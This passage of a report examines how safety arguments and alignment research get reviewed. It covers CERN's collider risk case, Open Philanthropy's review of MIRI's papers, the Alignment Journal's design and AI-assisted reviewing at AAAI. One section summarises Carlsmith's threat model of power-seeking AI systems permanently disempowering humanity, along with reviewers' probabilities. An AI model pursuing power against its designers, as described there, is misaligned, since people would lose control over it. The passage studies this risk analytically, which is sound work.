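Researchers have better evidence for estimating P(not A), the probability that a safety argument is flawed, than P(X|not A), the probability of a catastrophe if it is. They can estimate P(not A) by counting the errors that later checks found in similar studies. They have no such record for P(X|not A), because nobody has seen what happens when a collider's safety argument misses a real danger.

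But *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that people who have to choose can't avoid relying on rough and contested probabilities, even if they choose to do nothing. A reader who accepts the experts' figure of one in a billion is also guessing that the chance of a flaw, multiplied by the risk if there is one, is too small to matter. The formula makes that guess explicit so others can dispute it.

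This calculation is more useful for testing a claim than for producing a new one. If the limit is 1,000 expected deaths and the safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed has to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues think it would be too bold to assume this without a substantive argument, and conclude that CERN's report should not have settled the question. That seems too strict, because some of the evidence from cosmic rays would still hold if the paper on black holes had most kinds of flaw, so a figure below 0.15% is easier to defend than they suggest. But they are right that someone should have made the case explicitly. The same expectation is reasonable for any document that argues something is safe, including the risk reports that AI developers write.

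Ord and colleagues also address the worry that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They answer that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel out. This answer helps less with a speculative danger that has a mechanism of sorts, like strangelets, because people still have to judge how plausible the mechanism is.

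### Making a flaw less likely

Ord and colleagues distinguish three kinds of flaw that reviewers can look for: flaws in the background theory, in the model that applies it to a particular case, and in the calculations. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one team's software used imperial units and another's used metric. A second person can catch this kind of mistake by redoing the calculations.

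A faulty model is harder to spot because the numbers may all be correct. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield four to eight megatons. It yielded 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers missed the reaction even though they understood the relevant theory and knew how much was at stake.

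Errors in the theory itself are the hardest to catch. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's rate of heat loss that it was 20 to 40 million years old. His estimate was too low by a factor of more than 100, partly because nobody had yet discovered radioactivity, which heats the planet from inside. A reviewer at the time could have checked every line of his work and still missed the error.

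The best protection is a second argument that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. In the worked example, if a second argument also gives a risk of one in a billion and has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both arguments are flawed is one in a million. Assuming the risk in that case is still one in 10,000, the total risk falls from one in ten million to about one in 900 million.

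But if the second argument is flawed in one out of ten cases where the first one is, perhaps because both rely on the same textbook, the total is about one in 91 million. That is still a large improvement, but ten times worse than if the flaws were independent. The three steps in the black-hole paper are valuable because each covers some of the ways the previous one could fail. They would give more protection if separate teams had worked them out.

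Ord and colleagues also recommend dividing the experts into two teams. One tries to estimate the risk objectively while the other tries to show that the danger is real, and they criticise each other's work over several rounds. CERN's panel was asked for an opinion on a finished report. A team assigned to build the strongest case against the collider would have had more reason to look for a fourth way the argument could fail.

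## What happened when outsiders reviewed alignment theory and arguments about AI risk?

In 2016, Open Philanthropy was deciding how much to give the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit then doing mathematical research on AI safety. It found MIRI's work especially hard to evaluate because the work often fitted no academic subfield and few people had the background to judge it, whereas CERN could find five plainly qualified physicists to check its safety study. Open Philanthropy therefore set up an extensive review and published much of the result. Five years later, it asked outsiders to review an argument about AI risk, and this time it wanted a probability for each step.

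### Five results

MIRI's main research programme, Agent Foundations, studied how an ideal reasoner would handle problems that existing theory leaves open, such as how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical claims and how to trust a new version of itself. MIRI doubted that people could make very capable AI systems safe without understanding in principle how those systems reason.

MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, because the grant would pay for new researchers and the funder wanted to know what they might contribute.

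| Result | Subject | Outside reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | Software that lets a logical system reason about its own proofs | 1 |
| "Optimal Predictors" (unfinished draft) | Estimating answers that are too costly to compute | 2 |
| "Inductive Coherence" | Probabilities that respect the logical links between claims | 2 |
| "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" | Predicting calculations whose results arrive later and later | 2 |
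| "Logical induction" (not yet written up) | Combining the aims of the previous two | 0 |

The outside reviewers were seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Open Philanthropy's account of who read what covers only seven of the eight. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers also read each of the first four papers. The advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who all worked on AI. MIRI presented the fifth result in confidence to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, who was in charge of Open Philanthropy's AI grants. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the whole agenda, and the group then met for a day to compare impressions.

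Open Philanthropy assessed the quality of the work separately from its relevance to AI risk. It asked the outside reviewers whether each paper was sound and new, how hard the result was to get, and what it added to the theory of reasoning with limited computing power. It asked only the advisers whether more results of this kind would make AI safer.

This distinction mattered most for the first paper. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes an outside reviewer's estimate that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. One adviser agreed that the paper was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but doubted that the problem it addressed would ever arise, because they expected AI systems to reason mostly by rules of thumb and not by proving theorems. They rated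 it "less promising than usual" as safety research. A single overall score would have made the paper look mediocre, even though the adviser's doubts were about the problem and not the quality of the work.

### Betting on a digit of pi

"Inductive Coherence" deals with uncertainty about mathematical facts that nobody has worked out. Nobody knows the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi, so a sensible person would put the chance that it is 7 at about one in ten. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this. Because the digit follows from the definition of pi, the theory gives the claim a probability of 0 or 1, as though everyone had already done the calculation.

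The MIRI researchers wanted to give unproved claims sensible probabilities that are consistent with logic. For example, the probabilities of the ten possible values of a digit should add up to 1. No program can meet all these requirements for every mathematical claim, so they settled for an approximation. Their program takes a claim and a number n, which controls how much work it does, and its answer approaches a fixed probability as n grows. They also required it to behave well on sequences of claims in which each claim implies the next, and proved that a program can do this.

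One outside reviewer pointed out that the program's running time is doubly exponential in n. If it needs 2 to the power of 2ⁿ steps, for example, it takes about 4 billion steps for n = 5 and 18 billion billion for n = 6. The reviewer also suspected that no general method could tell a user how close the answer for a given n is to the final one.

An adviser raised a problem more specific to safety. The paper's standard allows the program to be certain of something it hasn't proved, as long as it would correct the mistake given more time. An AI system that has to act after limited thought could therefore meet the standard and still be dangerously overconfident.

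### A third of the money

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that its Agent Foundations research agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research it could fund. It called the second judgement particularly tentative. It summarised the advisers' view as being that the reviewed work was comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers also strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

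Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 for one year instead.

Open Philanthropy had several reasons for not refusing outright. MIRI had worked on these problems when few others did, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about them longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. If the reviewers were wrong and Open Philanthropy refused, MIRI would struggle to find the money elsewhere. The grant would also bring more researchers and a different approach into a tiny field, and MIRI had just started a second agenda, closer to mainstream machine learning, that might turn out better. Open Philanthropy also wanted to recognise MIRI's early work in explaining the alignment problem and the time its senior staff had spent on the review.

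Several of these reasons have little to do with the five results. Open Philanthropy thought it could have made a case for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose the one that best signalled its attitude. The review seems to have ruled out a large grant but had little effect on the size of the small one.

The published reviews also leave out some of the most important evidence, because they cover only the three finished papers. Outsiders can't read the very mixed reviews of "Optimal Predictors" or what Dewey and Christiano wrote about logical induction, a result MIRI considered more impressive than its older work.

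### Predicting bad reviews

Before sending out the papers, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI's director, Nate Soares, how he expected the reviewers to respond. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016) contains his forecasts and his replies to the reviews. The table compares his forecasts for the outside reviewers with what they wrote.

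| Paper | Bad | Middling | Good | Outside reviewers' opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Proof-Producing Reflection" | 25% | 65% | 10% | An important milestone, exceptionally well written |
| "Optimal Predictors" | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | Clear enough, but not very interesting |
| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 35% | 57% | 8% | Adds little, and the proofs need work |

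He was about right on the last two papers and much too pessimistic about the first. He had also said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws. However, one reviewer found gaps in the proof of the main result of "Asymptotic Convergence" and suspected that the authors could repair them with considerable effort. Soares accepted that the proof was "a bit lax", and a MIRI researcher posted clarifications.

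The two outside reviewers of that paper disagreed even about how hard the result was to derive. One thought a competent graduate student could do it in a day or two. The other thought a junior professor or postdoctoral researcher would need a couple of weeks, and a month or two to write a correct proof. Qualified reviewers also disagreed with each other in the experiments on grant review.

MIRI had also warned that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made progress. If that was true, bad reviews should hardly have changed a funder's mind. For example, suppose a funder thinks a line of research has a 30% chance of being valuable, and a reviewer would be unimpressed 80% of the time if it is valuable and 90% of the time if it isn't. One unimpressed reviewer should then lower the funder's estimate only to about 28%.

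chance it is valuable after a bad review = (0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.28

A good review would be more informative, because reviewers rarely write one:

chance it is valuable after a good review = (0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.46

MIRI's warning deserves some weight because it came before the reviews. But a group that was making no progress could give the same warning, so a funder can't simply accept it. The best test was to give someone much more time, which Open Philanthropy did. It remained unconvinced after Dewey's 100 hours and many conversations with MIRI's staff.

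### Two papers that belonged together

Soares agreed with the reviewers that neither "Inductive Coherence" nor "Asymptotic Convergence" was especially compelling on its own. The first is about respecting logical links between claims. The second is about learning from patterns, so that someone who has seen enough digits of pi will consider 3 and 5 equally likely for a distant digit. MIRI was interested in the pair because the simplest methods for achieving the two aims turned out to be incompatible. MIRI (2016) said the papers had led directly to logical induction, which made it more confident than the reviewers that the papers were steps in the right direction.

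This complaint about the review's scope is fair. Soares had counted the two papers as one result, but Open Philanthropy treated them as two. A reviewer asked to judge how difficult one paper's proof was can't easily give credit for noticing that its method conflicts with another paper's. Open Philanthropy could have sent both papers to the same people with a page from MIRI explaining the connection. But MIRI could have put that explanation in the papers, and it conceded that its exposition might have been weak.

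Some of the other disputes were easy to settle. One reviewer asked why MIRI hadn't used a standard method that averages forecasters' predictions and gives more weight to those with better records. Soares replied that "Asymptotic Convergence" contains a counterexample, a claim that anyone with the right training can check. In the example, each toss of a fair coin fixes a whole run of outcomes, each run is longer than the last, and the learner sees nothing until the run ends. After a long run of heads, the forecaster who always predicts heads has the best record, so the standard method becomes almost sure of heads even though the coin is fair.

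They can't check his answer to the complaint about speed in the same way. Soares said that MIRI wasn't looking for practical algorithms. Earlier theories of ideal reasoning describe procedures that no computer could carry out, so he considered a computable one progress even if it was absurdly slow. He and the reviewer agreed on the mathematics but disagreed about whether such progress would ever matter to a real AI system.

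Soares traced most of his disagreement with the advisers to two beliefs. He was more pessimistic than they were about making highly capable AI safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and more optimistic that basic research could change what kind of AI people build first. Reviewing a paper about unproved mathematical claims could not resolve either disagreement, and Open Philanthropy hadn't asked its reviewers about either one.

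### One enthusiastic reviewer

In 2017 Dewey published a fuller assessment of this kind of research. He estimated that if it reached maturity and researchers did little other work on alignment, it would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI. He lowered this to about 10% to allow for other approaches, especially training AI systems to reason in ways that people approve of.

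Dewey found no case in which a comparable theory had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. He also counted AI researchers' lack of enthusiasm as evidence against the work, though he knew such evidence could mislead. He thought MIRI's research on decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, was good philosophy, even though few professional philosophers had taken it up. He favoured supporting some of MIRI's theoretical work because hardly anyone else would fund it, but he was ambivalent about paying for more.

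That October, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or 2.5 times as much per year as in 2016. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) attributes the increase largely to two things. The first was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in the field. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparable who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. The second was that Open Philanthropy had by then made several other grants in AI safety, so a large grant to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

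In some ways this was a good example of how to correct a judgment. The 2016 review had considered logical induction before MIRI had written up the result, and Open Philanthropy had said that it would probably increase its support if a stronger case emerged. MIRI then wrote up the result, a well-qualified reader admired it, and Open Philanthropy changed its mind a year before it had planned to reassess the research in depth.

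But the funder also relied heavily on one new reviewer, whom it didn't name and whose review it didn't quote. It said that its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical of MIRI's research. By then it had consulted more than ten people, so one favourable opinion was weaker evidence than it would have been alone. With the figures used earlier, a single favourable review raises the chance that the research is valuable from 30% to 46%, but if only one of ten reviewers is favourable, the chance falls to 23%.

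That calculation is too harsh on logical induction, because most of the earlier reviewers had judged other papers and reviewers aren't interchangeable, but it is still a reason to ask more people. Before committing $3.75 million, Open Philanthropy could have chosen three more researchers of similar standing without knowing their opinions, paid them to review logical induction, and published everything they wrote.

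The grant may have been reasonable anyway. Open Philanthropy claimed only that it now had a more robust case for a "nontrivial chance" of extreme value, not that the research was probably valuable. For a bet like that, one expert's enthusiasm can matter more than the average opinion, as it seemed to for ARPA-E's programme directors. Other donors' judgement also mattered, because Open Philanthropy made the larger grant conditional on MIRI raising the other half of its budget elsewhere, according to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*. Open Philanthropy went on to give MIRI $2.65 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020, but its continued support doesn't show that the reviewer was right.

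### A probability for each premise

Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* deals with the kind of belief that divided Soares from the advisers. Carlsmith, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, completed a draft in April 2021. He broke the argument into six premises, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities. The result was about a 5% chance that AI systems seeking power against their designers' wishes would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070.

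Open Philanthropy sent Carlsmith's draft to outside reviewers and asked for their own probabilities. Its *Alignment report reviewer questions* told them that even rough numbers were better than words like "plausible" or "significant risk". Open Philanthropy has published 12 of the reviews, many with Carlsmith's replies. A thirteenth reviewer, an economist, declined to make their review public.

The table gives the answers of Ben Garfinkel and one of the other reviewers, with the premises simplified. "Such systems" are ones that outperform the best people at important tasks, make plans, and understand how gaining power would help them carry out those plans.

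| Premise | Garfinkel | Another reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| People will be able to build such systems by 2070 | 30% | 25% |
| They will have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 80% |
| Safe versions will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 15% | 40% |
| Some systems in use will seek power in very harmful ways | 50% | 65% |
| This will permanently disempower humanity | 30% | 20% |
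| That will be an existential catastrophe | 75% | 50% |
| All six | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The two totals are almost the same, but the reviewers had different reasons for optimism. Garfinkel thought developers might find it easy to select for systems that don't seek power. The other reviewer thought people would probably correct failures before losing control. If they failed to correct some AI systems, he or she thought, those systems' values might be only slightly wrong, or even better than human ones. Combining the higher of the two reviewers' answers to each question gives a total of 1.4%, and combining the lower answers gives 0.15%, a ninefold difference.

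Modest disagreements about each premise can therefore produce very different overall estimates. If a reviewer's six probabilities are all a third lower than Carlsmith's, the overall estimate falls from his 5% to about 0.4%. Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* called 5% "much too low". Rohin Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3% before looking at Carlsmith's numbers and later thought 4% was closer. He considered the gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's tiny compared with how uncertain they both were.

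Some critics thought the format lowered the estimates of risk. The product of six probabilities is small unless most of them are high, and people may forget to raise their estimate of a later premise when they assume the earlier ones are true. Soares thought it might be more natural to see catastrophe as the default, with several ways to reach it. A reviewer could then list what has to go right and multiply those probabilities, which would make safety look unlikely instead.

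Carlsmith accepted that the concern was real, but replied that when an argument is left whole, people can miss how many things have to be true at once. He added an appendix that restated it with fewer premises, in both positive and negative forms. Open Philanthropy later funded the forecasting company Good Judgment to put nearly the same questions to 21 people with strong forecasting records, along with one about this possible bias. A year after the draft, Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10%. The reviews may have contributed, but a year of AI progress could also have changed his mind.

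### What the comments added

The written comments show that the reviewers' numbers are less comparable than they look, because two reviewers could both answer 30% while imagining different futures. Garfinkel found the report much clearer than most writing on the subject, but still wasn't sure what "permanent disempowerment" meant, and asked whether it would include a world run by software copies of human minds. Carlsmith answered that it depended on whether the copies counted as human and whether people had intended the change, and that some cases were borderline.

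Garfinkel also questioned the assumption that one AI system would do the dangerous work. Organisations design space stations by dividing the job among thousands of people and machines, and AI systems might be organised similarly. Companies might then be a more useful analogy than human minds, and the greatest danger might come from how the parts interact. Carlsmith called this an important point. The six probabilities don't reflect it because it is an objection to how the report describes the problem.

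Averaging the reviewers' totals would have hidden nearly all of this. The breakdown helps a funder decide what to study next. For example, Garfinkel gave the third premise a probability of 15%, so a funder might support research on whether training can reliably stop AI systems from seeking power. But nobody could correct his estimate as the outside reviewer corrected MIRI's proof, because no existing calculation or experiment gives the right probability.

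Funders could use both methods on theoretical research. Before reading a paper, each reviewer could estimate the chance that its problem will arise in real AI systems and the chance that other research will solve it first. They would then check the proofs and revise their estimates. If a reviewer started and ended at 2%, the funder would know the low rating came from a belief the reviewer already held, not from a flaw in the paper.

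## Can a dedicated journal supply the review that alignment research lacks?

Open Philanthropy had to recruit its own reviewers for MIRI's theoretical papers, and did so for a single grant decision. The Alignment Journal, which opened to all authors in October 2026, aims to routinely provide expert review of such work. It pays its reviewers and plans to publish a summary of their views with every paper.

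### An idea from 2021

In 2021 a researcher proposed a "Journal of AI Alignment" on the Alignment Forum, a website for posting and discussing alignment research. Machine learning conferences were a poor fit for some alignment papers, including the one on logical induction, and a paper that appeared only online might never get detailed criticism. The proposed journal would have published signed reviews alongside each paper. Authors would have had to explain how their work could help align AI and whether publishing it might be dangerous.

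Many replies were sceptical. A new journal would have little prestige, so publishing there might not help anyone's career. One commenter had heard safety researchers dismiss papers in an existing journal on artificial general intelligence as probably not worth reading. Others feared that a separate journal would cut alignment researchers off from mainstream AI research, and one advised waiting until more alignment researchers held posts at leading universities.

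Some commenters also doubted that peer review produces useful feedback. One, who had published several physics papers, said the only useful referee comment they had received pointed out a typo in an equation. Another argued that referees mainly do quality control, and that the comments that advance a field, such as "combine your idea with this other one", come up in conversation or in private documents.

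The proposer replied that outsiders can't see comments in private documents, so they can't tell whether anyone has read a paper carefully. This is a good reason to have a journal even if authors learn little from its referees. The physicist's experience isn't universal, since one of MIRI's outside reviewers found gaps in a proof.

### What the founders want to fix

The plan that Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues published in *An Alignment Journal* in April 2026 starts from similar complaints. Traditional journals are slow, expensive and often unfamiliar with the problems that motivate alignment research. Machine learning conferences are quicker, but the Alignment Journal's founders think they favour short-term gains in what AI can do over understanding. Conference reviewers come from a limited pool, are rushed and have little reason to be thorough. Workshops filter papers poorly and don't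 offer formal publication. Forums provide fast feedback, but often only the most popular posts get deep expert scrutiny.

The NeurIPS experiments support part of this diagnosis, because a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. But they don't show that rushing caused the disagreement, and reviewers at a small journal will disagree too. The Alignment Journal's first listings mostly called for two reviewers per paper. If those reviewers were as reliable as the grant reviewers in earlier studies, the average of their two scores would have a reliability of only 0.29 to 0.54. The founders hope that careful matching and pay will produce better reviews. They may well do so, but hand-picked specialists at the Norwegian funders agreed with each other no more than general panel members did.

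### From submission to publication

The Alignment Journal's founders described their review process as tentative. It would work like this:

1. Authors post a preprint and submit the paper. An editor declines it or starts a review.
2. The journal announces the paper publicly, and any researcher can volunteer to review it or nominate someone else. Authors can suggest reviewers too, but editors will typically invite at most one of them. AI tools help editors find more.
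3. The reviewers and authors discuss the paper in confidence. The reviewers know who the authors are, but the authors don't know who the reviewers are.
4. If the journal accepts the paper, it publishes the reviewers' names by default, along with a public abstract by one of them.
5. If the journal rejects the paper, the reviewers stay anonymous. The authors may publish the discussion, and reviewers may post their own comments elsewhere.

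Frontiers, an open-access publisher, already hides reviewers' identities during review and names those who endorsed a paper only once it is accepted, according to its *Reviewer guidelines*. Naming reviewers only on acceptance protects a junior researcher whose criticism leads the journal to reject a senior researcher's paper. But it also protects a reviewer who unfairly gets a good paper rejected, as the founders acknowledge.

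Volunteers should be easier to motivate than people who agreed to review out of duty. They may also be the authors' friends or rivals, so editors will have to check why someone wants to review a particular paper.

### An abstract by a reviewer

After experts spend hours reading a paper, most journals make public only the decision to accept or reject it. The journal's reviewer abstract, now called a "review summary", is meant to preserve more of what the reviewers learned. In one to three paragraphs, it explains what the paper does, where it is weak, how it relates to earlier work and who would benefit from reading it.

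The founders tried this at ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference in the ILIAD series. They told reviewers to describe a weakness in detail instead of just calling something weak, so that readers could judge for themselves.

A paper by Aryeh Brill presented a mathematical model of how general abilities arise in AI. In the model, a system of limited size can spend its capacity on circuits that each help with one task, or on circuits that use more capacity but help with every task. Small systems use only the single-task circuits, and general abilities appear abruptly above a certain size. The reviewer, Rif Saurous, warned that nothing in the model learns, that the paper doesn't explain why so many general circuits appear at once, and that it is unclear which settings of the model are realistic. Without these warnings, someone who read only the abstract might take the model as a forecast about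 real systems.

Those caveats would help a funder or a forecaster more than an acceptance would. Readers could also have learned from such an abstract how MIRI's two companion papers fit together.

Authors can withdraw a paper from the Alignment Journal if they can't accept its reviewer abstract, and the journal then publishes neither, so readers will see only criticism that authors accepted. The journal's founders report very little conflict over the abstracts at ODYSSEY. That is encouraging, but there would also have been little conflict if reviewers had softened their criticism to avoid arguments.

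Rejected papers get no reviewer abstract. Since the journal requires a preprint, a paper with a fatal error will usually stay online after rejection, and its readers may never learn of the error. The Unjournal avoids this problem by publishing its evaluations whether or not the evaluators liked the work.

### What a review would pay

The founders expected to pay about $500 to $2,000 per review, and gave one possible formula as a starting point:

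payment = (100 + 20 × pages) × quality + 100 × weeks early + 300 for the reviewer abstract

The base payment for reviewing a 20-page paper is $500, made up of $100 plus $20 per page, excluding appendices. The quality multiplier is 2 for an "excellent" review and 1 otherwise. The nominal deadline is four weeks.

| Review of a 20-page paper | Base × quality | Speed bonus | Abstract | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
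| Standard, in four weeks | $500 | $0 | – | $500 |
| Standard, in three weeks | $500 | $100 | – | $600 |
| Excellent, in four weeks | $1,000 | $0 | – | $1,000 |
| Excellent, in two weeks, with the abstract | $1,000 | $200 | $300 | $1,500 |

At The Unjournal's target rate of about $50 an hour, $600 would pay for 12 hours of work. The Alignment Journal's founders thought an average of about $3,000 per paper was reasonable. They estimate that a typical US research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so reviewing it would add 1.5% to 6% to that cost.

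For a long paper, the formula rewards care much more than speed. An excellent review of a 20-page paper earns an extra $500, as much as finishing five weeks early. For a five-page paper, the base is only $200, so a standard review in two weeks pays $400, the same as an excellent one in four. Short papers can contain difficult proofs, and a reviewer in a hurry could easily miss a mistake. A fixed bonus for quality would solve this.

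The $300 fee for writing the abstract gives reviewers a reason to favor acceptance, because only accepted papers have one. They may also want the public credit. If each of two reviewers has an even chance of being asked to write it, acceptance is worth an average of $150 to each. That is probably too little to sway many people, but the journal could remove the financial incentive by paying the same amount for a summary of a rejected paper, even if it kept the summary private.

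Editors would also help decide which reviews were excellent, and in a small field they will often know the reviewers. The founders list favouritism among the risks, along with arguments over who deserved the bonus. As one safeguard, a second editor could grade the reviews without seeing the reviewers' names.

Payment may also weaken people's willingness to work for nothing. The founders cite blood donation and a case in Israel, where more parents picked up their children late after day-care centres started fining them for it. Reviewers who once felt they owed their field a careful reading might similarly come to see reviewing as a badly paid job. The founders said they would change or drop the payments if these had perverse effects.

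Some of the best-qualified reviewers can't accept payment for reviewing. The founders expect that most staff of government bodies such as UK AISI and the US national laboratories will have to refuse it, as will foreign graduate students on some visas. They plan to let these reviewers direct the payment to a nonprofit instead, but admit that this is a much weaker incentive.

### What the ODYSSEY trial can't show

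ODYSSEY used a simpler scheme, offering reviewers $200 for a useful review, another $200 if it was excellent, and $100 for writing the reviewer abstract. Papers averaged 2.5 reviews at about $300 each, so reviewing a paper cost about $850, including the abstract (2.5 × 300 + 100).

The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer follow-up questions after the conference. The founders suggest that tying pay to the whole conversation, not just the first report, might help. They also note that the conference's deadlines could explain the difference. When they described the trial in April 2026, they had not yet issued the payments or surveyed the participants, so they couldn't say whether reviewers thought the money was worth the effort.

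The scheme offered to pay every reviewer, so there was no unpaid group for comparison. It also had no speed bonus or length adjustment, so it didn't test those two main parts of the proposed formula. It did show that a small conference could get reviewers to write informative public abstracts.

To test whether paying alignment reviewers helps, the journal could offer payment in a random half of its invitations. It could then compare how many people accept and how quickly they finish, and have judges rate the reviews without knowing which reviewers were paid. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptances from 50% to 60%, the journal would need almost 800 invitations. If it takes four invitations to find two reviewers for each paper, that is about 200 papers, which would take a small journal a long time.

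Even then, the judges could be wrong about which reviews were best. In the pollution audits in Gujarat, organisers could reward accuracy because a second team repeated some of the readings. An editor who reads a confident, detailed review may not notice that it missed an error in the proof. The journal could pay another specialist to recheck the central argument in a random sample of papers, and base part of the quality bonus on the results.

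### Few specialists, fewer independent ones

Journals in many fields struggle to find reviewers. Bergstrom and Gross (2025), in *Will anyone review this paper?*, describe a growing shortage of willing and qualified reviewers, which they think may threaten peer review's long-term survival. Paying reviewers can make people more willing but can't quickly give them the expertise they need. One reviewer of MIRI's work thought that only about 20 people in the world could have started one of its projects immediately.

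Twenty people writing six reviews a year each could cover 60 papers, with two reviewers per paper. Conflicts of interest are a bigger problem than capacity. Many of the 20 will have written papers with a submission's authors, worked for the same organisation or competed for the same grants, and an editor who excludes everyone with such a conflict may have no reviewers left.

The founders propose recruiting reviewers from neighbouring fields such as mathematics, economics and philosophy. An outside mathematician can check a proof without knowing anyone in alignment, but would find it harder to judge whether the theorem matters for AI safety. The journal could sensibly pair one outsider to check the argument with one insider to judge its relevance, and disclose any ties they have to the authors in the published summary.

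### Who runs it, and what it will publish

According to the Alignment Journal, its eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions. They include Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT; Vanessa Kosoy, who leads a mathematical research programme on alignment; and Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford and Google DeepMind. Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay manage operations. The seven advisers include Paul Christiano, who also advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI, and Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician on OpenAI's safety team. An adviser can also act as an ombudsman for complaints about editors.

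The board partly addresses the 2021 worry about prestige. But authors still take a risk, because they can't publish the same paper in another journal or at a conference. The journal will consider papers that substantially extend earlier conference work, so some authors can publish at a conference first and then in the journal.

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supports The Unjournal, gave a smaller amount.

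A paper has to be correct, improve people's understanding of intelligent systems, and be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. Its main claim should also still matter if a particular AI model or benchmark disappears. A theorem, a precise conceptual argument, or a refutation of a published result can meet that standard. The editors also welcome rigorous experiments on misalignment in the most capable AI systems.

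The journal's editors will normally decline tests of what AI systems can do or tend to do if the paper makes no theoretical or conceptual advance. They are also unlikely to review work on governance or security engineering. Those exclusions cover much of the research that experts rated highly in the IAPS survey, such as tests for chemical and biological dangers. This focus makes sense for a journal meant to serve neglected theory, but a government that needs a test of a new model checked will have to find another reviewer.

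MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that anyone could submit. The journal's homepage then listed four papers under review and none as published. Those four papers needed nine reviewers in total but had three, and two papers had none, though the journal had only just opened to everyone. The founders hope to eventually publish papers about a month after submission and have promised to report their turnaround times.

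## How well can AI systems review research?

The Alignment Journal and the big machine learning conferences struggle to get enough expert reviews, so they are turning to AI systems for some of the work. These systems can suggest reviewers, check papers for errors, help people improve their reviews, predict the scores experts would give, or decide which papers to accept. Recent trials suggest they are already good at finding errors that a person can then confirm. There is much less evidence that they can judge whether a paper is important, and the conferences that tested them left acceptance decisions to people.

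### Finding reviewers

Suggesting reviewers is the safest of the five jobs, because an editor can dismiss a bad suggestion in seconds. It is also the least tested. In *AI in Peer Review*, Dase, Colin-Arce and colleagues mention that a Chinese government funder reports about 80% accuracy for software that recommends grant reviewers, but that figure means little unless we know what the funder counted as accurate.

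Many existing tools for finding reviewers use citations to determine which subjects are related, so they can miss an economist who studies the same problem as an alignment researcher but calls it something else. A language model might recognise the connection, which is why the Alignment Journal has made finding reviewers its first priority for AI tools. When it announced this plan, it had only anecdotal reports that editors found AI suggestions useful. It could learn more by mixing AI-suggested reviewers with those suggested by editors, then comparing how many in each group agree to review and how good their reports are.

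### Checking for errors

In late 2025 AAAI, a large AI conference, gave every paper that reached full review an AI review alongside at least two human ones. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the system produced 22,977 reviews in under a day for less than $1 each. It examined each paper in five stages, running code to test some of the mathematics and searching the web for earlier work, then criticised and revised its own draft. The reviews gave no score or recommendation.

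Authors and committee members submitted 5,834 survey responses. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors. But they also rated AI reviews worse for making technical errors (by 0.22 points) and for overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38). The most common complaint in written comments was poor judgement of a paper's novelty and importance. Responding was voluntary, and authors had less reason to resent the AI reviews, which couldn't recommend rejection. But even authors whose papers were accepted found the AI reviews more thorough.

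Biswas and colleagues also tested the system by having an AI model plant 783 errors, one at a time, in papers from the previous year's conference. A model then judged whether each review identified the planted error.

| Where the error was | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Story (the problem and the case for the method) | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
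| Evaluation | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

The significance stage caught 53% of those errors, more than the final review did, so the system sometimes found an error but left it out of the review.

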